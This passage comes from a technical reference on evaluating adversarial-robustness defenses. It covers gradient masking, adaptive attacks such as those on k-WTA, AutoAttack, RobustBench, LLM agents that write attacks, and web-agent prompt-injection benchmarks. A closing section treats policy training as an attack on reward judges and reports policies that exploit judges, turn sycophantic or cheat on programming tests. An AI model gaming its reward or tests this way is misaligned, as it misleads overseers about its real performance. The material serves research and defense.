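5. Allowing larger changes doesn't help the attack. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the attacker can't lose by the increase and should gain a lot.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its developers' own results. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

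Developers can also misread their own test results. One team built a defense from many small classifiers and reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by up to half the full range. Accuracy fell as the allowed change grew to that size, which the team took as evidence against gradient masking. But a change that large can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and with ten equally common classes, a classifier can't be right about more than a tenth of identical pictures. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this and later reduced the defense's accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget from a reported 57% to under 5%.

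The absence of all five signs does not rule out gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, but developers began to use it as a checklist. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defense that passes the checklist but still masks its gradients. It adds random noise to a network's weights, and the network learns how much noise to use. On 100 classes of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network scored 50.9% under ten steps of projected gradient descent, and the same kind of network with noise added scored 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's score fell to 44.5%, about six points below the network without noise. Ten steps is a weak attack, so the size of this deficit could change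 under a stronger one, but the original lead clearly came from noisy gradients.

### Thirteen defenses that had mostly faced "adaptive" attacks

Developers took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team therefore asked whether the newer defenses were robust, and selected thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Two of the papers had no adaptive evaluation at all, one had no explicit one, and the other ten included attacks described as adaptive.

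Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses. They contacted every team, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. In one case, they mostly ran the developers' kind of attack properly. An ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.01, based on an attack with ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified picture far away and moves towards the original, fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

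### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is the most instructive of the thirteen defenses because Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed it to destroy the gradient altogether. They knew of the work on obfuscated gradients and thought they could avoid its conclusion this way.

An ordinary network applies a simple function to the output of each layer before passing it on. The usual choice, called ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the others. k-WTA keeps only the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

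$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the version considered here, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size. When two units are nearly tied for last place among the winners, a tiny change to the picture can replace one with the other. The next layer multiplies each unit by different weights, so its input jumps, which can cause further changes in later layers.

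Such a network, as a function of the picture, is made of a huge number of small flat pieces that don't meet at their edges. The gradient at a point gives the slope of that point's piece, but the attacker can't use it to work out the height of the next piece. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer even a small change to the input is very likely to change the set of winners. Training still works because the jumps are rare when the weights change and the picture stays fixed.

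They tested the defense with four white-box attacks, and k-WTA won every comparison with ReLU. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the ReLU network scored 0.0% under the most effective attack and the k-WTA network 13.1%. With adversarial training, the scores were 43.6% and 50.7%. (Tramèr and colleagues give the second claim as 50.0%.)

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the second warning sign and didn't find it, since black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones. But all their black-box attacks were transfer attacks, which make adversarial images for one network and try them on another. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, so the check could hardly have exposed a defense that claimed 50%.

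Tramèr and colleagues began with projected gradient descent, using 400 steps where the original evaluation had used at most 40. The loss was erratic, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by luck. They then plotted the loss along a line leading away from an unaltered image. The loss repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level, all within changes of 0.1%.

The plot suggested the attack. If the slope at a single point is useless, the attacker needs the average slope over a wider area, where the jumps partly cancel and the general trend of the loss appears. At each step, they estimated this average from 20,000 random changes to the picture, with a standard deviation as large as the whole budget of 8/255. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. (The RobustBench entry whose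 score collapsed under AutoAttack was also a k-WTA network.)

Adding k-WTA to adversarial training therefore removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training gives. Thermometer encoding had a similar but milder effect, and Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several other combined defenses. Adversarial training only teaches a network to resist the pictures that the training attack finds. If the network's gradients lead that attack away from the hard pictures, the network never learns to resist them. The same weak attack then fails at test time, so the developer records a high score.

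### Why a reused adaptive attack is static

Many developers of the thirteen defenses had tested their own defense with an attack that defeated an earlier one, and called the attack adaptive because its inventors had adapted it to that earlier defense. Against the new defense it was a static adversary, however much computation it used, because nothing about the new defense had influenced its design. Athalye and colleagues had already applied the same rule to revisions of a single defense, saying that if the developer changes it after an evaluation, an adaptive attacker has to take the change into account.

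A good attack can fail against a new defense, such as the detector called The Odds are Odd. The detector adds random noise to a picture and measures how much the classifier's preference for its chosen class weakens. The preference weakens only slightly for ordinary pictures but tends to weaken more for adversarial ones, for one of two reasons. Attacks that make the smallest possible change leave the picture close to the border between two classes, so noise often flips the answer. Projected gradient descent pushes the picture far past the border, which makes the classifier abnormally confident, and noise removes much of that confidence.

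The developers knew that their defense was randomized, so they tested it with projected gradient descent plus EOT, the remedy for randomized defenses. EOT made the adversarial pictures resist noise but did not remove the abnormal confidence, because the attack still maximized the classifier's error. The detector did well, and the developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a change to the original picture that would make the classifier's scores match those of the picture they had picked, averaging over the noise as before. The altered pictures were neither too close to the border nor classified too confidently. They all fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged none of them, although it flags some ordinary pictures by mistake.

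Xiao and colleagues had argued that BPDA would fail on k-WTA, since they knew of no smooth substitute for the activation and any errors would build up from layer to layer. They may well have been right. Tramèr and colleagues did not use BPDA, and left it as an open exercise whether a smooth substitute exists. But even a correct argument that one known attack will fail covers only a static adversary, because an adaptive one can switch to a different attack.

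### Since 2020

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Adversarial training is still the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues), released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, found that twelve defenses for language models were also ineffective against attacks fitted to them.

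"Ensemble everything everywhere" describes an image defense that makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. The defense looked unusually promising. Besides a high score, the paper reported that attacks with no limit on the size of the changes produced changes that looked like the target class, so an attack aimed at "cat" produced something like a cat. Robust models often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

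Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the developers' attack rather than the defense. They retrained the model's last layer so that every picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but this one found 60%. The test estimates how much an attack misses on a particular architecture, which is otherwise hidden.

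They then fitted an attack to the defense. AutoAttack had left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and projected gradient descent with 500 steps left 54.0%. The defense combines its predictions with an unusual function that masks gradients. When they made the adversarial images on a copy that took a plain average instead, accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defense's random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), brought it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss brought it to 11.3%. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the fall is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

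The attack in the first version of their report had a bug that let it make changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defense. The attackers now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

### What a broken defense proves

A successful attack proves that a defense is vulnerable, as long as the pictures stay within the budget, because anyone can measure the changes, run the classifier and count its mistakes. No such check can confirm that a defense is robust after an attack fails. Confidence in the 47% for adversarial training therefore comes mostly from the years since, in which many skilled people have had reason to push the figure much lower and have not managed to.

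Neither study measured a failure rate for defenses in general, although all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked failed. Athalye and colleagues covered every defense of a certain type at one conference, nine papers in all. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defense because it clearly illustrated some idea, and when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they didn't pick the failures afterwards. But dozens of published defenses are minor variants of adversarial training, and a random sample would include many of those and probably fewer failures. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample, the result would be compatible at the 95% level with a true failure rate as low as 79%.

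Which defenses researchers can attack also depends on whether the code still runs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 sufficiently different defense papers with public code, tried for a few hours to run each defense, and succeeded with 46. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. The robustness claims of the other 165 are harder to refute, though there is little reason to think those defenses are more robust.

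For ranking, the larger difficulty is that fitted attacks differ in effort. Sorting the table from Athalye and colleagues by accuracy would put Defense-GAN first, at 55%, ahead of adversarial training, partly because it was tested on easier pictures and with a different budget. But Athalye and colleagues also argue that the principle behind Defense-GAN gives 0% accuracy, because its generator can produce adversarial pictures and a perfect search would pass them on unchanged. The real search is imperfect and spoils these pictures, so the researchers had to use a BPDA attack, and the 55% reflects the point where they stopped, with that attack succeeding 45% of the time.

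Tramèr and colleagues also stopped their attacks at different points, since they wanted to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, not to bring every defense to zero accuracy. One of their thirteen defenses, Mixup Inference, blends each picture with others before classifying it. Their attack reduced its accuracy from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense. They expected more steps to lower the figure further, but stopped because each step took a lot of computation. For k-WTA, which they reduced to 0.16%, they had used 20,000 random changes on every step. The two figures therefore don't show exactly how far apart the defenses are.

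A defense's rank can depend on how much computation the attack uses. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a defense that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many stages. An attack that needed little computation left 69% accuracy. An attack that computed the gradient through the entire defense left about 20%, and took two days on two data-centre graphics processors. *ADBM* (2024) examined DiffPure, a well-known defense of this type with a reported accuracy of 70.64%, and found that even the improved adaptive evaluations by two later teams had been insufficient.

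Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust because it takes ten times as long to break. But a tester with a fixed amount of time will overstate accuracy more for the defense that is slower to attack. Fitted attacks can reverse a ranking decisively when they cut one defense's accuracy from 50% to almost zero, as they did with k-WTA. They are much less useful for ranking two defenses a few points apart, because the difference may come from how much effort testers put into attacking each one.

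## A standard attack suite and the leaderboard it reordered

A tester can put equal effort into attacking every model by running the same attacks with the same settings. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. They had noticed that even developers who tried to follow published testing guidelines could badly overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without adjustment for each new defense. Two of AutoAttack's four parts are improved versions of projected gradient descent, the attack that most developers were using. Croce and Hein thought they could fix two of its weaknesses, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

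### Auto-PGD and its step size

Ordinary projected gradient descent uses the same step size throughout an attack. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, with seven different step sizes. The loss usually levelled off early, so the remaining steps achieved little. The best step size also varied between networks, so a tester who uses one step size for all of them will attack some of them poorly.

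Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The tester chooses only the number of steps, which is 100 in AutoAttack. The first step size is twice the budget, or 16/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 threat model, enough to carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also keeps some of the previous move. If $z$ is the picture that an ordinary step from $x_k$ would reach, and $\Pi$ is again the projection into the ball, the next picture is

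$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

The algorithm checks its progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far hasn't improved since the last check, and the algorithm did not halve the step size at that check.

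After halving its step size, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The long first stage explores the whole ball, and later stages search more and more closely around the best image.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of the ordinary attack on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It did worse mostly on models where an extremely large step worked best. An attack with such steps is closer to a random search, so its success suggests that these models mask their gradients.

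### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The cross-entropy loss first turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and then takes $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

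When the classifier is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is tiny. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient is a problem only when the computer rounds it to zero, which has no sign.

Suppose the true class scores 20 higher than every rival. Each rival then has a probability of about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, which a computer can represent. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the classifier's answer to any picture, so it is exactly as robust. But each rival's probability is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

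One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the evaluation had a cross-entropy gradient of zero for almost every colour value, so projected gradient descent barely lowered its accuracy. Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Without that correction, even Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only reduced accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. The full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

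### A loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{t - r}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $t$ is the true class's score, $r$ is the highest score of any other class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The numerator is the true class's lead over its best rival. If the true class scores 10 and the next two classes score 6 and 2, the loss is $-4/8 = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by ten gives $-40/80$, which is the same, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing either. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier picks a wrong class. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses the numerator alone and therefore still depends on the scale.

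AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise the score of one chosen wrong class above that of the true class. It repeats the attack for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, accuracy was lower under the targeted version than under the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points.

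The choice of attack loss mattered most for a CIFAR-10 network whose developers had replaced the usual training loss with their own and reported 31.4% robust accuracy. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 93.52% on unaltered images to 89.48%. With the DLR loss, the targeted version lowered it to 0% and the untargeted version to 0.49%. A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked this network as the most robust in the field, when it had no robustness.

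### FAB, Square Attack and the worst case over all four

The other two attacks work differently, so they might succeed where both versions of Auto-PGD fail. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the predicted class. It treats the border between the true class and a target class as flat near the current picture, and uses the gradients of the scores to move toward it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within the budget.

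Square Attack uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

A picture counts as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. The suite combines attacks partly because a single one can fail almost completely. On the k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network, FAB did not fool the classifier on any picture, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. On another network, FAB did better than Square Attack. Square Attack left accuracy at 71.43%, FAB at 58.13% and cross-entropy Auto-PGD at 2.06%.

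Attacks with similar success rates can also fool a network on different images. One network's accuracy was 29.73% against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and 29.10% against FAB, but 26.93% against the four attacks together.

The DLR version was the most dependable attack, though not always the best. On every model, it came within 12 points of the most effective attack. The largest gaps for the others were 89 points for the cross-entropy version, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. On the nine MNIST networks, Square Attack did at least as well as every other attack.

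### What happened to the ranking

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception had 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a published figure of 52.81%, which its developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

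Twenty-five of the models were CIFAR-10 networks with the usual 8/255 budget. The table lists the eight with the highest published scores, along with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the baseline many developers were trying to beat.

| Defense | Published accuracy | Published rank | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
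| Bilateral adversarial training, one network | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled pictures | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another network | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 58% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
| Adversarial training after pre-training | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
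| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
| Adversarial training (baseline) | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Under AutoAttack, the baseline's score fell by three points, but it rose seven places because only nine of the sixteen networks with higher published scores still beat it. A researcher who had built on the published leader would have been using a method that scored well below the baseline.

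Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

By this reference's calculation from Croce and Hein's figures, the rank correlation between the published and AutoAttack orders of the 25 networks is about 0.38. The five networks that lost more than 20 points, all from the top eight published scores, contribute 73% of the sum of squared rank differences. Among the other 20, the correlation is about 0.94. Removing the networks that moved most is bound to raise the correlation, but 0.94 is high enough to show that the published order of the rest was nearly right.

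Not all of the other 20 were measured accurately, though. The bottom three lost between 15 and 32 points, but none moved by more than one place because they were already last. The errors that damaged the ranking were concentrated at the top, as one would expect when high published scores come partly from overestimation. Published accuracy exceeded AutoAttack's figure by an average of 19.8 points for the top eight networks and 3.6 points for the next fourteen.

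Most of the drop in accuracy at the top of the leaderboard seems to come from the choice of loss. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left all five networks within 4 points of their published accuracy. The leader's published accuracy was 68.7%, and this attack left it at 71.40%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left it at 37.54%.

Applying the same attack to every model does not guarantee a reliable ranking. Ranking the 25 networks by cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone gives a correlation of only about 0.17 with the AutoAttack ranking, lower than that of the published figures, and places the network with no robustness first. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss alone nearly reproduces the AutoAttack ranking, with a correlation above 0.99.

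Some of the published figures in this comparison come from a subset of the test pictures, while AutoAttack ran on all of them for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which could swap neighbours in the ranking but could not explain a fall of 20 points or more. Croce and Hein also had to retrain two of the 25 networks, but the five networks with large falls were all publicly released by their developers. AutoAttack's scores are also upper bounds, so 0.38 measures agreement with a better ranking, not with the true one.

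### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, it is the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. An earlier site had listed developers' claims next to attacks sent in by outsiders, but outsiders did not send them often enough. RobustBench's maintainers instead run AutoAttack on each new entry themselves, and they accept only classifiers on which they expect it to work. An entry must meet three conditions:

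1. Its gradients must not be zero in general. This excludes defenses that round the input to a few levels, such as thermometer encoding.
2. It must give the same output every time it sees the same picture. Random choices make gradients noisy, and they also complicate the definition of robust accuracy, because the answer can change from one run to the next.
3. It must not run an optimization of its own while classifying, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for a matching picture. Following the gradient back through such a search is very difficult or very expensive.

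Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defenses that break these rules often make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since a defense of an excluded type could be robust. They prefer to test fewer defenses reliably, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

The rules do not catch every misleading score, so AutoAttack also prints a warning when the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks. This automates a check for one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, a black-box attack that beats white-box ones. When the RobustBench paper came out, the k-WTA network was the only entry with this flag.

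Developers know in advance which attacks they will face, and could tune a defense to them. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to attack the entries with adaptive methods, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. For the three leading entries in 2021, the developers had added another attack to AutoAttack, and it lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points.

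By 2025, the best score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had reached 73.71%. Croce and colleagues report in the software's documentation that the project's table of downloadable models then contained 75 defended networks and one ordinary network, which scored 0%. The network that had come first in the original AutoAttack evaluation, with 59.53%, was 35th.

The same table seems to show a small reversal caused by adaptive attacks. MeanSparse modifies a trained network to filter out small variations in its internal values. On one leading network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, a record at the time. But the table, which gives the best available estimate of each model's accuracy under attack, lists the modified network at 68.94%, below the original's 71.07%. Presumably a later attack found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. The project's tables list six MeanSparse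 networks across three image datasets, and each ranks below an unmodified network of the same architecture.

Small errors can change the order in the middle of the leaderboard, where the 22 networks from 35th to 56th place are within 3.4 points of one another.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, found that many leaderboard figures were still too high. Their program, AutoAE, automatically builds a combination of attacks, starting with none. At each stage it tries every attack in a pool with every possible number of steps, and adds the one that makes the classifier mislabel the most additional images per step. It stops when no addition helps or the total number of steps would exceed a limit.

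This greedy method works well because of diminishing returns. An attack gains nothing by breaking an image that another attack has already broken, so adding it to a combination never helps more than adding it to a subset of that combination. Liu and colleagues proved that the greedy combination achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same pool and number of steps. The guarantee covers only the model used to build the combination.

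Liu and colleagues built one combination of attacks for each of two ways of measuring the size of a change, using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network each time. They then ran both combinations, unadjusted, on 45 leading RobustBench defenses. The combinations did at least as well as existing ones on all but one defense, and they beat the best known result on 29. Nobody had fitted them to those 29 defenses, so a stronger static procedure was enough to lower the scores. Like Croce and Hein, Liu and colleagues offer their attacks only as a minimal test.

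### Can anyone automate an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and colleagues reply that standard attacks can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the benchmark restricts which models may enter. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Tramèr and colleagues were discussing defenses of any design, while RobustBench excludes the designs that most often need tailored attacks.

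The k-WTA network satisfies all three of RobustBench's rules, yet AutoAttack still overestimates its robustness. AutoAttack reduced its published robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, and extra restarts of Square Attack reduced it further to 7.40%. The network would rank 23rd with either of the lower figures if placed among the 25 networks above, which have almost the same budget.

AutoAttack did much worse on "Ensemble everything everywhere". It left the defense with 61.8% accuracy, which would rank about 25th in the 2025 table. The fitted attack left it with 11.3%, lower than every defended network there. The case supports both sides, because the standard attack failed badly, but RobustBench's second rule would have kept this defense off the leaderboard for making random choices.

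Tramèr and colleagues' own results also give some reason to expect automation to work. They broke all thirteen defenses they studied with known techniques, and a computer can search through combinations of known techniques. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that builds an attack for each defense by searching through combinations of reusable parts taken from existing adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the others.

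Such a search can only find attacks that can be built from its parts. In 2021, the program's developers thought that inventing a truly new attack could not yet be fully automated. Tramèr and colleagues read each defense's code, formed a hypothesis about why the earlier attacks had failed, and often wrote a new loss function to test it. To automate that work, a program would have to work out how an unfamiliar defense operates.

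### AI agents that write attacks

Language models can read code, so they might be able to do this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents 51 defense implementations from research papers, with 1,000 pictures to alter for each. They also included 24 defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyze. An attack counted as successful if it reduced a defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

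The agent had to work in four stages, first getting the defense running, then making it possible to compute gradients through it, then trying a one-step attack, and finally extending that attack to many steps. The best agent on the research defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22 and the third for 13, and it broke 11.

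Most failures therefore occurred in the programming, before the attack itself. But the agent also struggled with the part that Tramèr and colleagues regard as essential. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a correct remedy. The results did not improve significantly when the model's context included a paper describing a successful attack on the defense.

The agents' ranking depended on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. Of the research defenses, the older model broke 6 and the newer one broke 11. A developer who had chosen an attacker based on the simplified exercises would have picked the one that did worse on real code.

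These counts come from early 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The attacks already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At those prices, a leaderboard could give every entry its own adaptive attacker with the same budget. This would treat entries equally, as AutoAttack does, while fitting the attacks to each one.

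Equal budgets would not guarantee equal gaps, however. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. A leaderboard based on those agents would have ranked defenses higher for having outdated code. Newer agents may have overcome this obstacle, but a defense can still score higher because it is harder for an agent to work with.

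By 2026, researchers were routinely using language models to adapt attacks to defenses, mostly to test defenses that protect AI agents from malicious instructions. In *APEX* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and optimized each one against a single defense, using feedback from the defended agent. The researchers had chosen three existing attack methods in advance, so the model adapted only the content of the attacks.

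*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a test that limits the attacker to ten rounds. The attacker places misleading instructions on a web page, sees how the defended agent responds, and revises the instructions for the next round. It starts afresh for each page and each defense, so it can't use what it learned about one defense against another. The limit makes the comparison fairer, but a defense that would fail in the eleventh round gets the same score as one that would never fail.

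## Argument by analogy: a policy in training compared with an attacker

The attackers discussed so far were people or programs trying to make a model fail. Several researchers argue that training a policy against a reward judge also attacks the judge, even though nobody intends it to.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues considered a neural network that scores outcomes by how much people would value them, and a second network whose task is to earn high scores. They wrote that the second network has an incentive to "find and exploit any errors" in the first, much as adversarial examples exploit a classifier's errors. They concluded that developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

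*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues for the same view from the training objective. Training maximizes the judge's output, so anything that raises this output, including an exploit, counts as progress. The attacker can be as simple as gradient descent, and many successful attack algorithms are much simpler than the networks they defeat. The essay gives the example of a program that FAR.AI researchers trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player. Starting from random play, the program won decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time.

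In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) make the strongest claim, that the policy itself "acts as an adaptive adversary".

### Where the two match

| Feature | Attacker on an image classifier | Policy training against a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a wrong label | a high score, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Permitted inputs | any picture within a fixed distance of the original | any text, though the policy is very unlikely to write most of it |
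| Information | usually everything, including gradients | the judge's scores for the policy's own answers |
| Budget | often thousands of tries per picture | often eight tries per question, but thousands of questions |
| Order of moves | after the developer finishes the defense | after the developer freezes the judge, unless the developer retrains it |

The analogy holds best for the order of moves, since the policy keeps changing after the judge is fixed. It holds less well for information, because the policy is trained without the judge's gradients. The closest image attack is Square Attack, which also uses no gradients. Its success against the k-Winners-Take-All network suggests that hiding the gradients may not protect a judge much.

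The budgets differ more than their totals do. Square Attack gets 5,000 tries at each picture and starts afresh on the next. In Wang's experiments, the policy got eight tries at a question and between 9,600 and 16,000 in a whole run, but every try adjusted the same weights. Training therefore favors flaws that work on many questions, such as a judge accepting a lone "{", and will probably miss a flaw specific to one question.

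An adaptive attacker also changes method when one fails, but a policy in training does not. Its answers change in response to the judge, but the developer chooses the training algorithm in advance, and the algorithm stays the same when progress stalls. In this respect a policy is more like AutoAttack than like a researcher who studies a defense and writes a new loss function for it.

Developers can use the analogy to decide what to measure. Image leaderboards changed order under adaptive attacks, so a developer has good reason to suspect that a judge's rank on a fixed test will change once a policy trains against that judge. Whether it does depends on how unequal the judges' hidden flaws are and how many of those flaws a policy finds, and experiments on image classifiers cannot measure either one.

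### A policy can earn reward honestly

An attacker on an image classifier succeeds only by causing an error, whereas a policy trained against a reward judge can raise its score either by causing the judge to err or by giving better answers.

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy for a given question depends on the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the judge's score $J$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{J(y)/\beta}.$$

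Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. If the judge scores every answer 1 or 0, all answers that score 1 get the same factor, whether right or wrong.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Before training, 45% of all answers are right and accepted, and 10% are wrong and accepted. Training with a small $\beta$ almost eliminates rejected answers, which raises accuracy from 50% to 82%. An attacker rewarded for fooling the same judge would drive accuracy to zero.

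The judge's false-positive rate would approach 100% even as the policy's accuracy improved, because nearly all the wrong answers left would be ones the judge accepts. A rising false-positive rate doesn't prove that training has made the policy worse, so the developer has to measure accuracy too.

This protection is weak on hard questions. If 1% of the policy's answers are right at the start, the same judge and formula give a final accuracy of about 4%. Graded scores can remove the protection. With $\beta = 0.01$, the probability of a wrong answer that scores 1.0, relative to that of a right answer that scores 0.9, rises by a factor of about 22,000.

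In practice, a policy's true performance often improves at first and then stops improving. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's score with true performance during training on three tasks. On a test of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, score and performance rose together for a long time before diverging. On a programming task where the policy could cheat on the tests, true performance collapsed soon after the policy discovered how to cheat.

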